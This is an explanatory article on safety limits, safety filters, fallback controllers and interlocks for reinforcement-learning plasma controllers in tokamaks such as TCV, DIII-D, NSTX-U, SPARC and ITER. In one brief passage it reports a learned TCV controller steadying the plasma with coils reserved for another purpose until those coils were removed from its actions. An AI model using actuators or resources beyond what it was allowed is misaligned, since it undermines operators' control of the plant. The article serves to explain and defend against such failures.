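# Safety limits around learned controllers in fusion and other high-energy plants

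## What a learned controller does in a tokamak and what can go wrong

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into ions and electrons. The aim is to keep the plasma hot and dense enough for its nuclei to fuse and release energy. Tokamaks so far have been experiments, not power plants. In each discharge, or shot, the machine forms a plasma, holds it for between a fraction of a second and several minutes, and ends it. Throughout the discharge, the plasma control system, a set of real-time computers and programs, reads the sensors and sends commands to the magnets and the heating.

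In recent years several laboratories have let a neural network send some of those commands. Such a network is called a learned controller because it learns its control rule by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, usually in a simulator. Engineers cannot tell from the network's weights what it will do in every condition the machine may reach, so they surround it with limits that it cannot change. These limits define a safe envelope, the set of states and commands within which people may operate the plant, as control engineers call the physical machine. What the envelope must do depends on how a plasma behaves when control fails, and how quickly.

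### How a tokamak holds a plasma

Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a field that closes on itself in a ring helps trap them. The toroidal field coils, which encircle the tube of the ring, supply that field, but particles still drift across it to the wall. A tokamak therefore also drives a large electric current through the plasma, whose field bends the lines into helices. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), a study of the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, describes these helical paths as crucial to confinement. The control system moves and reshapes the plasma by changing the currents in the poloidal field coils, which run the long way round the machine.

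Most of the fast measurements come from outside the plasma. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller tested on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 m high. The controller reads 34 wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 field probes and the currents in 19 control coils. None of these measures the plasma's edge directly, so a person or program has to infer it. Microwaves and beams of fast neutral atoms heat the plasma, and valves let in fresh gas. On DIII-D, machine-learning controllers can request all three, according to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025).

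Nearly all tokamak designs stretch the plasma vertically because an elongated plasma keeps its heat better, but this makes its vertical position unstable. Coils above and below the plasma stretch it by carrying current in the same direction as the plasma's own, since parallel currents attract. The two pulls cancel midway between the coils. If the plasma moves slightly upward, the upper pull strengthens and the lower one weakens, so the plasma moves further up. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for this instability using the decay index, n = −(R/B)(dB/dR), where B is the vertical field and R is the distance from the machine's central axis. When n is negative, a displacement Z grows exponentially, as Z(t) = Z₀ exp(γt), unless a controller opposes it. The moving plasma induces currents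 in the metal vessel, which slow the growth enough for power supplies to respond but do not stop it.

The growth rate γ rises steeply with elongation. On TCV, it was 150 per second for a plasma 1.44 times as tall as it was wide, and more than 1,400 per second for one 1.9 times as tall as it was wide. If growth stays exponential up to 5 cm, a 1 mm error reaches that size in about 26 ms at the lower elongation and in under 3 ms at the higher one.

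### Disruptions and vertical displacement events

A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma's confinement and current. *Prospects for Disruption Handling in a Commercial Tokamak Fusion Reactor* (Eidietis, 2021) divides it into stages. In the thermal quench, the plasma's heat escapes to the wall within milliseconds and can melt or erode it. In the current quench, the plasma current dies away, which drives currents through the vessel. These interact with the machine's strong magnetic field to produce forces that can bend metal. The collapsing plasma current can also accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light, and a beam of these runaway electrons can cut deep enough into a component to open a water leak.

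In a vertical displacement event (VDE), control of the plasma's height fails first, and the plasma drifts into the wall while it still carries its heat and current. On EXL-50U, a compact tokamak at the Chinese company ENN, Xing and colleagues counted 95 disruptions in 251 discharges (38%) and traced 77% of them to VDEs. Artola, Redl and colleagues expect unmitigated VDEs to do the worst wall damage of any disruption (*3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events*, 2026). Mitigation here means injecting material, usually frozen pellets, that makes the plasma radiate its energy over the whole wall. Without it, most of the energy runs along field lines into narrow patches of the wall.

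The harm depends heavily on how much energy the plasma holds. Artola and colleagues compared two unmitigated vertical displacement events at JET, the large European tokamak in England. One plasma held 0.21 MJ of heat and left no visible melting. The other held 2.2 MJ of heat and about four times the magnetic energy of the first, and it melted beryllium tiles and threw off droplets. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, should hold about 350 MJ of heat at full performance, some 160 times as much as the more damaging JET plasma. Forces rise too. *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan* (Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives the main electromagnetic forces inside the vessel as proportional to plasma current times magnetic field.

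So far, estimates of how much damage a VDE would do in ITER come from simulations. Artola and colleagues modelled one at the full plasma current of 15 million amperes, in which 637 MJ of magnetic energy went into the wall. The tungsten surface melted only slightly over most of the affected panels and for up to several tens of milliseconds at exposed edges, which is milder than older models had predicted. But the modelled plasma held only 25 MJ of heat. Losing vertical control at full performance could do considerably more damage, though they expect this to be extremely rare.

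So ITER's planners limit the number of disruptions. *Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) sets out a "disruption budget", in which each event uses up some of the load cycles that components can withstand before fatigue, force or erosion ends their life. For a machine without a mitigation system, *Disruption and Runaway Electron Mitigation on ITER* (Sugihara, 2009) put the lifetime at 20 disruptions, fewer than 10 vertical displacement events or fewer than 4 runaway-electron events, depending on the load. Those figures are for an older design with a beryllium wall. The wall is now tungsten, which melts at a much higher temperature, but the present plan is still cautious. ITER will start with a wall that has no water cooling, partly so that operators can learn about disruption loads without the risk of a damaged wall leaking water. Yoon and colleagues require that unmitigated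 disruptions become very few once the water-cooled wall is installed.

A small research tokamak can tolerate disruption rates that would ruin a large one. Eidietis rates a disruption as acceptable in today's research machines, most of which don't need mitigation, but unacceptable in ITER, where an early, controlled shutdown is fine. In a power plant that has to run continuously for 18 months, even a controlled shutdown is a failure unless the designers have included heat storage to cover restarts. The *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) points out that a mitigated disruption still reduces operating time, and *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites an economic analysis in which even moderate disruption rates raised the price of electricity enough to threaten fusion as a business.

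### One network in place of several loops

Separate feedback loops usually control the magnets. Engineers first compute the coil currents they expect a planned plasma shape to need. They then add controllers for the plasma's height, radial position and current, tuned so that they do not disturb one another. A further loop corrects the shape using a real-time estimate of the plasma's edge. Most of the loops are PID controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. This arrangement generally works, but Degrave and colleagues note that each new plasma shape takes substantial engineering effort.

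Reinforcement learning replaces the tuning with trial and error, and the height controller that Xing and colleagues trained for EXL-50U is a very simple example. At each step the network receives an observation, the height Z of the plasma relative to the midplane. It returns an action, a number between −1 and 1, which the software scales to between −180 and +180 volts on the coil that pushes the plasma up or down. A simulator of the plasma, coils and vessel then computes the next height. The reward is the old distance from the midplane minus the new one, |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|, so it is positive when the plasma moves towards the midplane and negative when it moves away. The run stops after 500 steps, or immediately if the plasma strays by 5 cm. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a network with four layers of 256 units, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to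 make actions that earned more reward than expected more likely. After 100,000 steps, about ten seconds of plasma at the control loop's rate, the team froze the weights and tried the network on the real machine.

The network held the plasma steady during its assigned time windows on more than ten discharges. In seven that the team analysed, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable with the existing PID controller's, and it drove the coil less hard. In a simulated test with a moving target, the PID controller had less than half the time-weighted error of the plain network, which did better than the PID controller only after the team added a conventional integral term. Learned controllers are attractive more for their simpler design than for their accuracy. On TCV, a single network controlled all 19 coils, and a new plasma shape required a new reward and, in most cases, one to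 three days of training.

### How fast things happen

The times below come from several machines, and the ITER entries are simulations or plans. For the vertical error, the time listed is how long it takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

| Process or action | Time | Machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle of the magnetic control loop | 0.1 ms | TCV | Degrave and colleagues |
| Growth of a vertical error | 0.7 to 7 ms | TCV | Degrave and colleagues |
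| Thermal quench in a VDE | 0.5 to 3 ms; about 6 ms | JET; ITER (both simulated) | Artola and colleagues |
| Gas valves affect the plasma | 1 ms | DIII-D | *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* |
| Beam or microwave power affects the plasma | 10 ms | DIII-D | *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* |
| Current quench in a VDE | 16 to 52 ms; 240 ms | JET; ITER (both simulated) | Artola and colleagues |
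| Control of temperature, density and current profiles | tens of ms to over 100 ms | DIII-D | *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* |
| An operator notices, decides and acts | seconds | any | general experience |
| Fast controlled ramp-down of the current | about 60 s | ITER (planned) | Eidietis |

An operator is too slow for everything above the last two rows. Princeton Engineering (2024) reported a learned system that forecast one kind of instability up to 300 ms ahead, about the length of a slow blink. People therefore choose the targets and limits before the discharge and review what went wrong afterwards. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes the same division of labour for PACMAN, the software that runs learned models on DIII-D, which makes the split-second decisions while people set the goals. Any protection that has to act within a discharge must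 also be automatic.

The range of timescales also explains why DIII-D doesn't use a single controller for everything. PACMAN's target cycle time is 5 to 50 ms. That is fast enough for heating and profiles, but an unstable plasma could hit the wall between two commands, so separate, faster loops control position and shape.

### Why a good average is not protection

Training rewards a controller for its average performance, so a rare but serious failure may barely affect its score. Under the EXL-50U reward, ignoring the discount on later rewards, a run in which the plasma starts on the midplane and drifts to the 5 cm cut-off scores −5 cm. If a network lost the plasma this way once in a thousand runs and held it perfectly in the others, its average score would be only 0.05 mm below perfect.

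Experiments have the same weakness because there are so few of them. After ten discharges without a loss of control, the true loss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For ITER at high current, Lehnen gives targets of roughly one disruption per hundred discharges and mitigation of 99% of current quenches, which together allow one unmitigated current quench in 10,000 discharges. Demonstrating a rate that low by trial alone would take about 30,000 discharges without a failure. Plasma time is also scarce. Eidietis estimated that DIII-D had accumulated less than three and a half days of it from 1987 to 2021.

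Nor does a clean record on one kind of discharge guarantee the next of the same kind. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) quotes a finding from JET that even nearly identical pulses cannot all avoid disruption, because some of the causes are outside anyone's control. Degrave and colleagues draw the practical conclusion about their own network. Its training penalised conditions that lead to disruptions, yet they do not promise that it will avoid them, and they advise a separate layer of protection on any tokamak that cannot tolerate the result. A full envelope has these parts, in the order in which engineers would build them:

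1. Limits define the plasma states and the commands that the facility will allow.
2. Command checks, placed between the network and the hardware, cut back or reject any command that is too large or changes too fast.
3. A fallback controller, simpler than the network and already trusted by the operators, takes over when the network fails or leaves its permitted range.
4. A disruption predictor estimates from the sensor readings whether a disruption is coming and raises an alarm, if possible while there is still time to act.
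5. An interlock, separate from every controller, blocks an action or forces a shutdown when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold.

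## Deciding where the limits lie

To define an envelope, engineers have to turn possible damage to the machine, such as a bent coil support or a melted tile, into numerical limits that a computer can compare with sensor readings thousands of times a second. Some limits describe what the hardware can withstand, and engineers can calculate these before any plasma exists. Others describe what the controller can still correct, and these change with the plasma.

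### From damage to a number

Magnet coils have the clearest hardware limits. Current heats a coil, and the magnetic field pushes on it. The force on coil i is Fᵢ = Iᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼIⱼ, where the I terms are the currents in the coils and the plasma, and the coefficients aᵢⱼ depend on geometry. Because each force depends on products of currents, limiting each current separately rules out safe combinations. Woolley, Titus and colleagues illustrate this in *Digital Coil Protection System (DCPS) Algorithms for the NSTX Centerstack Upgrade* with two coils 4 m across and 1.23 m apart, in which no force may exceed 200 kN. The safe pairs of currents fill an irregular region, but separate limits would confine operators to a much smaller square inside it, because the limits would have to be low enough to be safe with both coils at their maximum together.

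A power supply can't exceed its maximum voltage, so this limit needs no enforcement. But it caps how fast the coil current can change, and therefore how hard a controller can push the plasma.

One common limit on the plasma itself is a minimum edge safety factor, the number of times a field line near the edge goes the long way round the ring for each time it goes the short way. Driving more current through the plasma lowers this number, and the plasma usually disrupts if the number falls to about 2. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) uses a lower bound on the factor as the safety constraint for a simulated tokamak, while the controller tracks separate targets for the plasma's pressure and current distribution.

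Density also has an upper limit, the Greenwald limit, above which tokamak plasmas tend to disrupt. In units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, it equals the plasma current in millions of amperes divided by πa², where a is the minor radius, half the width of the plasma, in metres. For ITER, with 15 million amperes and a minor radius of 2 m, that gives about 1.19. *Burn and density control in uncertain tokamak models with prescribed error bounds* (Berger, 2026) sets the operating point at 85% of the limit in a simulation of ITER. There is a lower limit too, because the divertor, which takes the exhaust heat, needs a minimum density to keep that heat off its surfaces. Staying below the upper limit is harder than it looks because fuelling can add particles but can't remove them, and in Berger's model new fuel takes about 3.5 seconds to become plasma. A controller that has injected too much can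 only stop and wait, so it has to stop injecting well short of the limit.

The limit on how close the plasma may come to the wall leaves it very little room to move. SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, will probably run with a gap of about 2 cm between the plasma and the wall on its outer side so that its radio-frequency heating can reach the plasma. Nelson, Garnier and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak*, counted a simulated plasma as saved only if it stayed at least 1 cm from the wall throughout its recovery.

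Engineers also have to write down limits that seem too obvious to mention. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that a learned controller on TCV steadied the plasma with coils that the facility kept for another purpose, until the team removed those coils from the controller's list of actions.

All these limits except the coil and voltage ratings concern the plasma, and often the important question is whether the controller can still bring it back under control. *Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation* (Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues, 2020) calls the edge of the region where this is possible a controllability boundary, and distinguishes crossing it from a hardware failure. A plasma can cross it while every coil is working and within its rating. The two kinds of limit also interact, because a coil at its maximum current, though undamaged, cannot supply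 more current to counter the next disturbance.

### The recoverable set

A simple model shows where the controllability boundary lies. Let x be the plasma's vertical distance from its target and u the controller's command, which cannot exceed U in either direction. Then

dx/dt = gx + bu, with |u| ≤ U,

where g is the growth rate of the instability and b is the speed that one unit of command gives the plasma. The first term carries the plasma away from the target, faster the further it has gone. The second is the controller's push.

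Suppose the plasma is above the target. The best available command is a full push downward, u = −U, which makes the speed gx − bU. The plasma moves back only if this is negative, so recovery requires

|x| < R, where R = bU/g.

The states within R of the target form the recoverable set. At exactly R, the coils at full strength can only hold the plasma in place, and beyond R the plasma escapes whatever the controller does. Stronger coils enlarge the set, and a faster instability shrinks it.

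That result assumes an immediate response. If the correct command comes only after a delay T, with no input in the meantime, a starting error x₀ grows to x₀ exp(gT). This must still be below R, so the starting error must satisfy

|x₀| < R exp(−gT).

A faulty controller can do worse than nothing. If it pushes outward at full power for the time T, the plasma reaches (x₀ + R) exp(gT) − R. Setting this below R gives

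|x₀| < R(2 exp(−gT) − 1).

The right-hand side falls to zero when exp(gT) = 2, or T = ln 2/g. After that time, even a plasma that started exactly on target is lost.

Degrave and colleagues reported a growth rate of about 1,400 per second for their most elongated plasma on TCV. At that rate, the doubling time, ln 2/g, is 0.5 ms, or five cycles of the control loop. One cycle without input shrinks the recoverable set by 13%, and one cycle of a full command in the wrong direction shrinks it by 26%. If the plasma starts halfway to the boundary of the set, two such wrong cycles are about enough to lose it.

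Larger machines with thicker metal walls allow more time. The times in the table are ln 2/g, where g is the growth rate reported by Degrave and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues, or *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026).

| Machine | Growth rate per second | Time before a full wrong command is unrecoverable | Source of growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
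| ITER (design) | 5 to 20 | 35 to 139 ms | *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* |
| NSTX-U | 30 to 120 | 6 to 23 ms | *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* |
| SPARC (design) | mostly below 100 | about 7 ms or more | Nelson and colleagues |
| DIII-D | 100 to 400 | 1.7 to 7 ms | *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* |
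| TCV, elongation 1.44 | 150 | 4.6 ms | Degrave and colleagues |
| TCV, elongation 1.9 | 1,400 | 0.5 ms | Degrave and colleagues |

The time from the centre, ln 2/g, does not depend on b or U. A bigger power supply doesn't lengthen it, since it strengthens the wrong command as much as the correction. Giving the learned controller a lower voltage limit than its replacement does lengthen it. If the learned controller may use only half the voltage and its replacement may use all of it, the time rises to ln 3/g, or about 0.8 ms on TCV.

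### What the one-dimensional model leaves out

In the model, a command acts on the plasma instantly. In a real machine, voltage takes time to build up current in a coil, and the metal vessel then screens the plasma from the coil's field until the currents induced in the metal die away. Engineers therefore simulate the power supplies, coils, vessel and plasma together. They displace the plasma, switch on the controller and find the largest displacement from which the plasma recovers. This maximum controllable displacement is the practical counterpart of R.

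Nelson and colleagues found that the largest vertical displacement the control system could correct in SPARC's baseline plasma was about 3.5 cm, or 6 to 7% of the minor radius. Experience on several tokamaks shows that operators lose vertical control when this limit is 2%, while 4% is marginal, above 5% is safe and above 10% is robust. The expected disturbances in SPARC are mostly below 3%, but several at once could reach 5%, or 2.9 cm, leaving a margin of only about 0.6 cm.

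The disturbance then determines the hardware ratings. Nelson and colleagues displaced a family of simulated plasmas by 5% of the minor radius and varied the current limit of the coils that control height. The controller recovered every plasma at 20,000 and 25,000 amperes, but failed to recover several of the fastest-growing ones at 15,000. Longer delays required more voltage. With a sensor filter time of 0.2 ms, 300 V was enough to recover every plasma, but with 1 ms it took about 450 V. *Yinsen* (2026), a design study for a tokamak that could power ships, also starts from the disturbance, requiring recovery from displacements of 5 to 10 cm, partly because the ship will move.

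Growth rate alone can also be a poor measure of how hard a plasma is to control. When Nelson and colleagues removed steel stabilising plates from the simulated SPARC, the growth rate rose from 73 to 91 per second, yet the controller brought the plasma back slightly faster. The plates had slowed the plasma but also screened it from the control coils. In the simple model, removing them raised both b and g, and R hardly changed.

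Disturbances that persist during the recovery shrink the set further. If something pushes the plasma outward at a speed of up to D, the controller has only bU − D left, and the boundary moves in to (bU − D)/g. A recoverable plasma can also still be unsafe. Nelson and colleagues expect a plasma displaced by the full 3.5 cm to touch the wall on its way back, so they based the design on clearance from the wall instead.

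The growth rate is uncertain. A common simplification lets the plasma move but keeps its internal current pattern fixed, and according to *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* it tends to underestimate the growth rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If the true rate is twice the estimate, R and the time available are both half their calculated values. For SPARC, a few nonlinear simulations came within 10% of the linear result, but this is reassuring only for the plasmas simulated. The growth rate also varies during a discharge, so Humphreys and colleagues propose estimating it continuously on ITER and running a separate control loop that acts weakly when the plasma is far from the boundary and more strongly as it approaches.

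### Barrier functions and minimal corrections

Knowing the boundary doesn't yet tell a computer which commands to allow. A barrier function supplies that rule. It is a smooth function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) describes the method as limiting how fast safety may decay. In its simplest form, every safe state must have at least one permitted command for which

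dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the region h is large and may fall quickly. On the edge h is zero and may not fall at all, so a plasma that starts inside stays inside.

Take the vertical model again and put the upper edge of the safe region at x = r, so that h = r − x. Substituting the equation of motion gives a ceiling on the command:

u ≤ [α(r − x) − gx]/b.

A mirror-image rule covers the lower edge. At x = r the ceiling is −gr/b, an inward push that the supply can deliver only if gr/b ≤ U, which means r ≤ R. The safe region must therefore fit inside the recoverable set, whatever the value of α.

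A safety filter applies the rule to a controller that knows nothing about it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) writes one out for a satellite that must not point its instrument at bright objects. At each step the filter solves

u_safe = arg min |u − u_RL|²,

searching only among commands that respect both the actuator limits and the safety constraint. Here u_RL is the command from the learned controller. If that command is already acceptable, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest one that is.

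For the plasma, suppose r is 0.8R and α equals g. The ceiling is then U(0.8 − 2x/R). At the centre, the filter trims only upward commands stronger than 80% of full power. At 0.4R it blocks any upward push, and at the edge, 0.8R, it requires a downward push of at least 80%. With α five times larger, it would change no commands until the plasma reached 0.5R, and then act more abruptly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers industrial users one such setting. The extreme case is the "perfect" filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). It intervenes only when a command would take the system straight out of the largest set in which it can be kept safe, so it interferes least but has no margin for error.

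Any such filter depends on a valid model. If the true growth rate is 1.5 times the assumed one, the real boundary is at 0.67 of the calculated R, and a filter that keeps the plasma within 0.8R will let it reach states from which it can't recover. Wabersich and colleagues' guarantee that their filter will keep to its constraints holds only while disturbances stay within an assumed bound.

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the plasma's state. Magnetic sensors locate the plasma indirectly, and Nelson and colleagues allow for noise equivalent to a displacement of 0.3 to 2.7 cm on SPARC, where the recoverable distance is 3.5 cm. Smoothing the signal reduces the noise but adds delay, which further shrinks the set of recoverable states. Even a perfect measurement becomes out of date between control cycles. On TCV at the highest growth rate, the controller can undo one cycle of full outward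 command only if the plasma was within 0.74R when the cycle began, so the filter's limit has to leave a margin for a whole cycle.

Finally, a filter can only choose among the available commands, and sometimes none of them is good enough. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) simulates a controller that solves a constrained optimisation of this sort for a plasma like that of ARC, the power plant planned to follow SPARC. The test disturbance is a sudden jump in internal inductance, a measure of how concentrated the plasma current is. The controller corrected a jump of 0.10 within 0.4 seconds. After a jump of 0.25, one coil hit its voltage limit at once, before the optimiser could shift the work to other coils. No available command was then good enough, and the plasma moved by more than 6% of its minor radius in 0.4 seconds.

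### Filters on real and simulated tokamaks

The closest thing to such a filter in a tokamak experiment keeps coil currents within their limits. *Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm* (Frattolillo, Mele and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it on TCV. At each step, the program uses the measured currents and the controllers' latest requests to estimate where the currents will settle. It changes nothing unless a current would settle outside its limits. In that case, it finds the correction that brings all the currents within limits while minimising a weighted sum of the squared changes in plasma shape and in current. It also hides the expected change in shape from the shape controller, which would otherwise counteract the correction.

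The team tested the method without straining the coils by setting artificially low limits, first on one circuit and then on three. The experiment showed that a tokamak's control computer can solve the problem in real time, and ITER's planners are considering the same method. The method gives a weaker guarantee than a barrier function because it constrains where the currents will settle but not the path they take. The upstream controller was also conventional rather than learned.

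*First experimental demonstration of plasma shape control in a tokamak* (2025) built the limits into the controller itself by using model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and discards any plan that breaks a constraint. This approach reduces the need for a separate filter, but it requires a model of how the plant will respond, and engineers can't add it to a network they have already trained.

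Berger's method needs a less detailed model and uses only general facts about the plant, such as how many steps separate an actuator from the quantity it affects. It keeps density and stored energy inside bands preset by the operator. To stay within the sign, size and rate limits of ITER's actuators, it shifts the target whenever they cannot deliver the controller's command. The proof that density and stored energy stay inside the bands holds only if these shifts remain bounded. The bands also move with the target, so a large shift could still take the plasma to a state the operator did not intend. Berger suggests that a controller of this type could take over from a learned one near the edge of a band. The evidence for the method so far is a proof and a simulation.

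### How NSTX-U protects its coils

NSTX-U, a compact tokamak at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), has a protection system that enforces hardware limits whatever controller is running. An upgrade doubled the machine's magnetic field and plasma current, and doubling the field quadruples the magnetic loads. In a readiness review, PPPL (2014) warned that the plasma control system could direct the power supplies to overload the structure. The designers first tried to make the supports strong enough for the worst loads the supplies could produce. According to Titus, Woolley and Hatcher (2011), in *Stress multipliers for the NSTX upgrade digital coil protection system*, the result was too bulky and expensive. The designers instead sized the supports for 96 planned operating scenarios plus some headroom and relied on a computer to keep the machine within those limits, so the structure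 is protected from larger loads only while that computer works.

Erickson, Tchilinguirian and colleagues (2014), in *NSTX-U Digital Coil Protection System Software Detailed Design*, describe what it does. Every 0.2 ms it reads the plasma current and 16 coil currents, each from two separate sensors, and uses the larger reading of each pair. From these it calculates heating, forces and twisting loads. In operation it tracked about 400 forces, torques and stresses, according to *Impact of the Digital Coil Protection System and Plasma Shutdown Handler*. It shuts down the coil supplies if any of these conditions holds:

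- A calculated value is outside its limits now.
- A worst-case projection puts a value outside its limits before the next cycle.
- A disruption before the next cycle would push a value outside its limits.

The last condition matters because the plasma current and the coils are coupled like the windings of a transformer, so if the plasma current vanishes in a disruption, it induces extra current in the coils. The program estimates the resulting coil currents as I + L⁻¹M I_pl, where I is the list of present coil currents, I_pl is the plasma current, M describes how strongly the plasma couples to each coil, and L describes how the coils couple to themselves and one another. It then recalculates the forces with these higher currents. A set of currents that is acceptable with a steady plasma can still cause a trip if the coils could not withstand a disruption.

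Shutdown also takes time, which Woolley and colleagues compare to a driver's braking distance. After the command, up to 4.25 ms can pass before the power supplies drop to zero volts, and the coil currents then take much longer to decay. Meanwhile the coils keep heating, falling current in one coil can raise the current in another, and the plasma, now without control, will disrupt. The program therefore has to trip early. For heating, it adds up the square of the current over time and adds I²τ/2, the amount that will accumulate as the current decays with time constant τ. For forces, the original 2011 concept simulated the aftermath of a shutdown twice in every cycle, once with the plasma current unchanged and once with it gone at the start, because nobody can predict when the disruption will come. As with the recoverable set, the system must act while its corrective action, here only shutdown,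 can still keep every load within its limit.

The designers also planned for faults in the protection itself. The computer sends a regular pulse, or heartbeat. If the pulse stops, the machine shuts down. Woolley and colleagues specified two separate computers and duplicate sensors, so that no single failure could both give the plasma controller false information and disable the protection.

Because a trip ends the discharge and leaves the plasma to disrupt, the system is meant to act rarely. *NSTX-U Digital Coil Protection System integration with existing Plasma Control System* describes a second copy of the system with the same algorithms but tighter limits, so that it always trips first. Erickson and colleagues expected this to allow a controlled shutdown. The older machine staggered its limits similarly, with headroom that PPPL lists as rising from 1% in the first layer to 15% in the last.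 The coil limits protect the magnets by sacrificing the plasma, which is reasonable on NSTX-U. On ITER, the disruption itself can damage the wall, so a limit that ends the discharge abruptly would prevent one kind of harm but risk another.

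## Enforcing limits in training and on every command

NSTX-U's protection system ends the discharge when triggered, so engineers prefer a controller that seldom triggers it. They can train the network to respect limits by penalising it in simulation each time it crosses one. They can also add software after the network to trim or block its commands. Tokamak experiments have used both methods, in very different proportions.

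### How a network learned its limits on TCV

In 2022 the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs TCV, reported the first tokamak magnetic controller trained with reinforcement learning. A single network sent a voltage request to each of 19 control coils 10,000 times a second and had learned most of its limits in training.

Degrave and colleagues trained the network entirely in a simulator, which calculated how the voltages changed the currents in the coils and vessel, and how the plasma moved and changed shape in response. Because the simulator did not model how heat spreads through the plasma, the team varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution at random from run to run, within ranges taken from experimental data. The network did not receive these values, so it had to learn a rule that worked across the whole range. The simulator also added sensor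 noise, delays and voltage errors like those of the real machine.

Each run began from the state of an earlier TCV plasma at the planned moment of handover and usually covered one second. At every step the program compared the plasma's current, shape and other properties with their targets, turned each error into a score between 0 and 1, and combined the scores into one reward. A perfect second of control earned 100 points.

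During training, the operating limits served as termination conditions. If a coil current went above its maximum, for example, or the edge safety factor left its permitted range, the simulator stopped the run and gave the network a large negative reward. The network also lost any reward from the rest of the run. The simulator took five small time steps for each command and checked the conditions at each step, so a brief violation between two commands also ended the run.

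The team used the same technique, which it called "learned-region avoidance", to keep the network away from states that the simulator modelled poorly. It also helped with a fault in TCV's power supplies, which can stick at zero output when a coil current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. After the team marked currents near zero as undesirable, the network learned to raise the voltage when reversing a current.

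During training, the network added random variation to its commands to explore. The team removed this variation on the real machine, so the same measurements and targets always produced the same voltages. Other tasks took up half of each 100-microsecond control cycle, which left 50 microseconds for the network. The team compiled the network into fast code and tested its timing before each use.

In the experiments, a conventional controller formed the plasma and control switched to the network at a preset time, 0.0872 seconds into the discharge in the main test. The network steadied the plasma current at 110,000 amperes, raised it to 150,000 and stretched the plasma from 1.24 to 1.44 times as tall as it was wide. It then moved the plasma vertically by 10 cm and formed an X-point, a place where the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge cross and lead the exhaust away. It then returned the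 plasma to its starting shape and lowered the current for a safe shutdown. The team considered errors of up to 5,000 amperes and 2 cm reasonable for this test. The root-mean-square errors in the table, which covers the main test and four more demanding plasmas, are all smaller.

| Plasma on TCV | Error in current (amperes) | Error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test sequence | 620 | 0.75 |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1,200 | 1.6 |
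| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2,600 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity (D shape reversed) | 3,500 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake (two X-points brought close together) | 500 | 0.65 |

These errors come from discharges in which control worked, so they are little help in estimating how often it would fail. Degrave and colleagues do not rule out disruptions, and they suggest a simpler fallback controller or an interlock as extra protection for tokamaks that are less tolerant of them.

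### Why a penalty has no force at run time

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up on the same machine, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) point out that the reward is not computed during deployment. TCV runs only a fixed formula that turns 92 sensor readings and a list of targets into 19 voltages. The penalty for excessive coil current helped set the numbers in that formula during training, but the formula never compares a coil current with its maximum. If the plasma enters a state unlike any in training, the formula still produces voltages, with no check on whether they are leading to a violation.

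Even during training, a penalty only puts a price on violations. Let R be the reward for tracking the targets, p the probability that a run ends in a violation, and P the total cost of such an ending, including the lost reward. Training then roughly maximises

E[R] − Pp,

where E[R] is the average tracking reward. A riskier way of controlling the plasma pays off whenever the tracking reward it adds is greater than P times the probability it adds. If a violation costs 200 points, one extra point of tracking is worth up to a 0.5% higher chance of losing the plasma. A larger penalty lowers the risk that the network will accept, but no finite penalty makes it zero.

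Strict rewards can also prevent learning. When Tracey and colleagues trained networks to form the snowflake shape, those given a strict reward for the positions of the X-points from the start mostly failed, because they received almost no reward for partial success and so had little to guide them. A network trained first with a lenient reward and then with the strict one did much better. The experiment concerned accuracy rather than safety, but a severe safety penalty could cause the same problem.

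A plasma on TCV later disrupted 0.58 seconds after handover to one of these two-stage networks. The network had brought the two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.7 cm, with an average tracking error of 1.74 cm, versus 3.66 cm in the comparable 2022 discharge. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, and its edge switched back and forth between the two X-points before the disruption. The reward had discouraged undesirable plasma states during training, but it was no longer being computed when the oscillation began.

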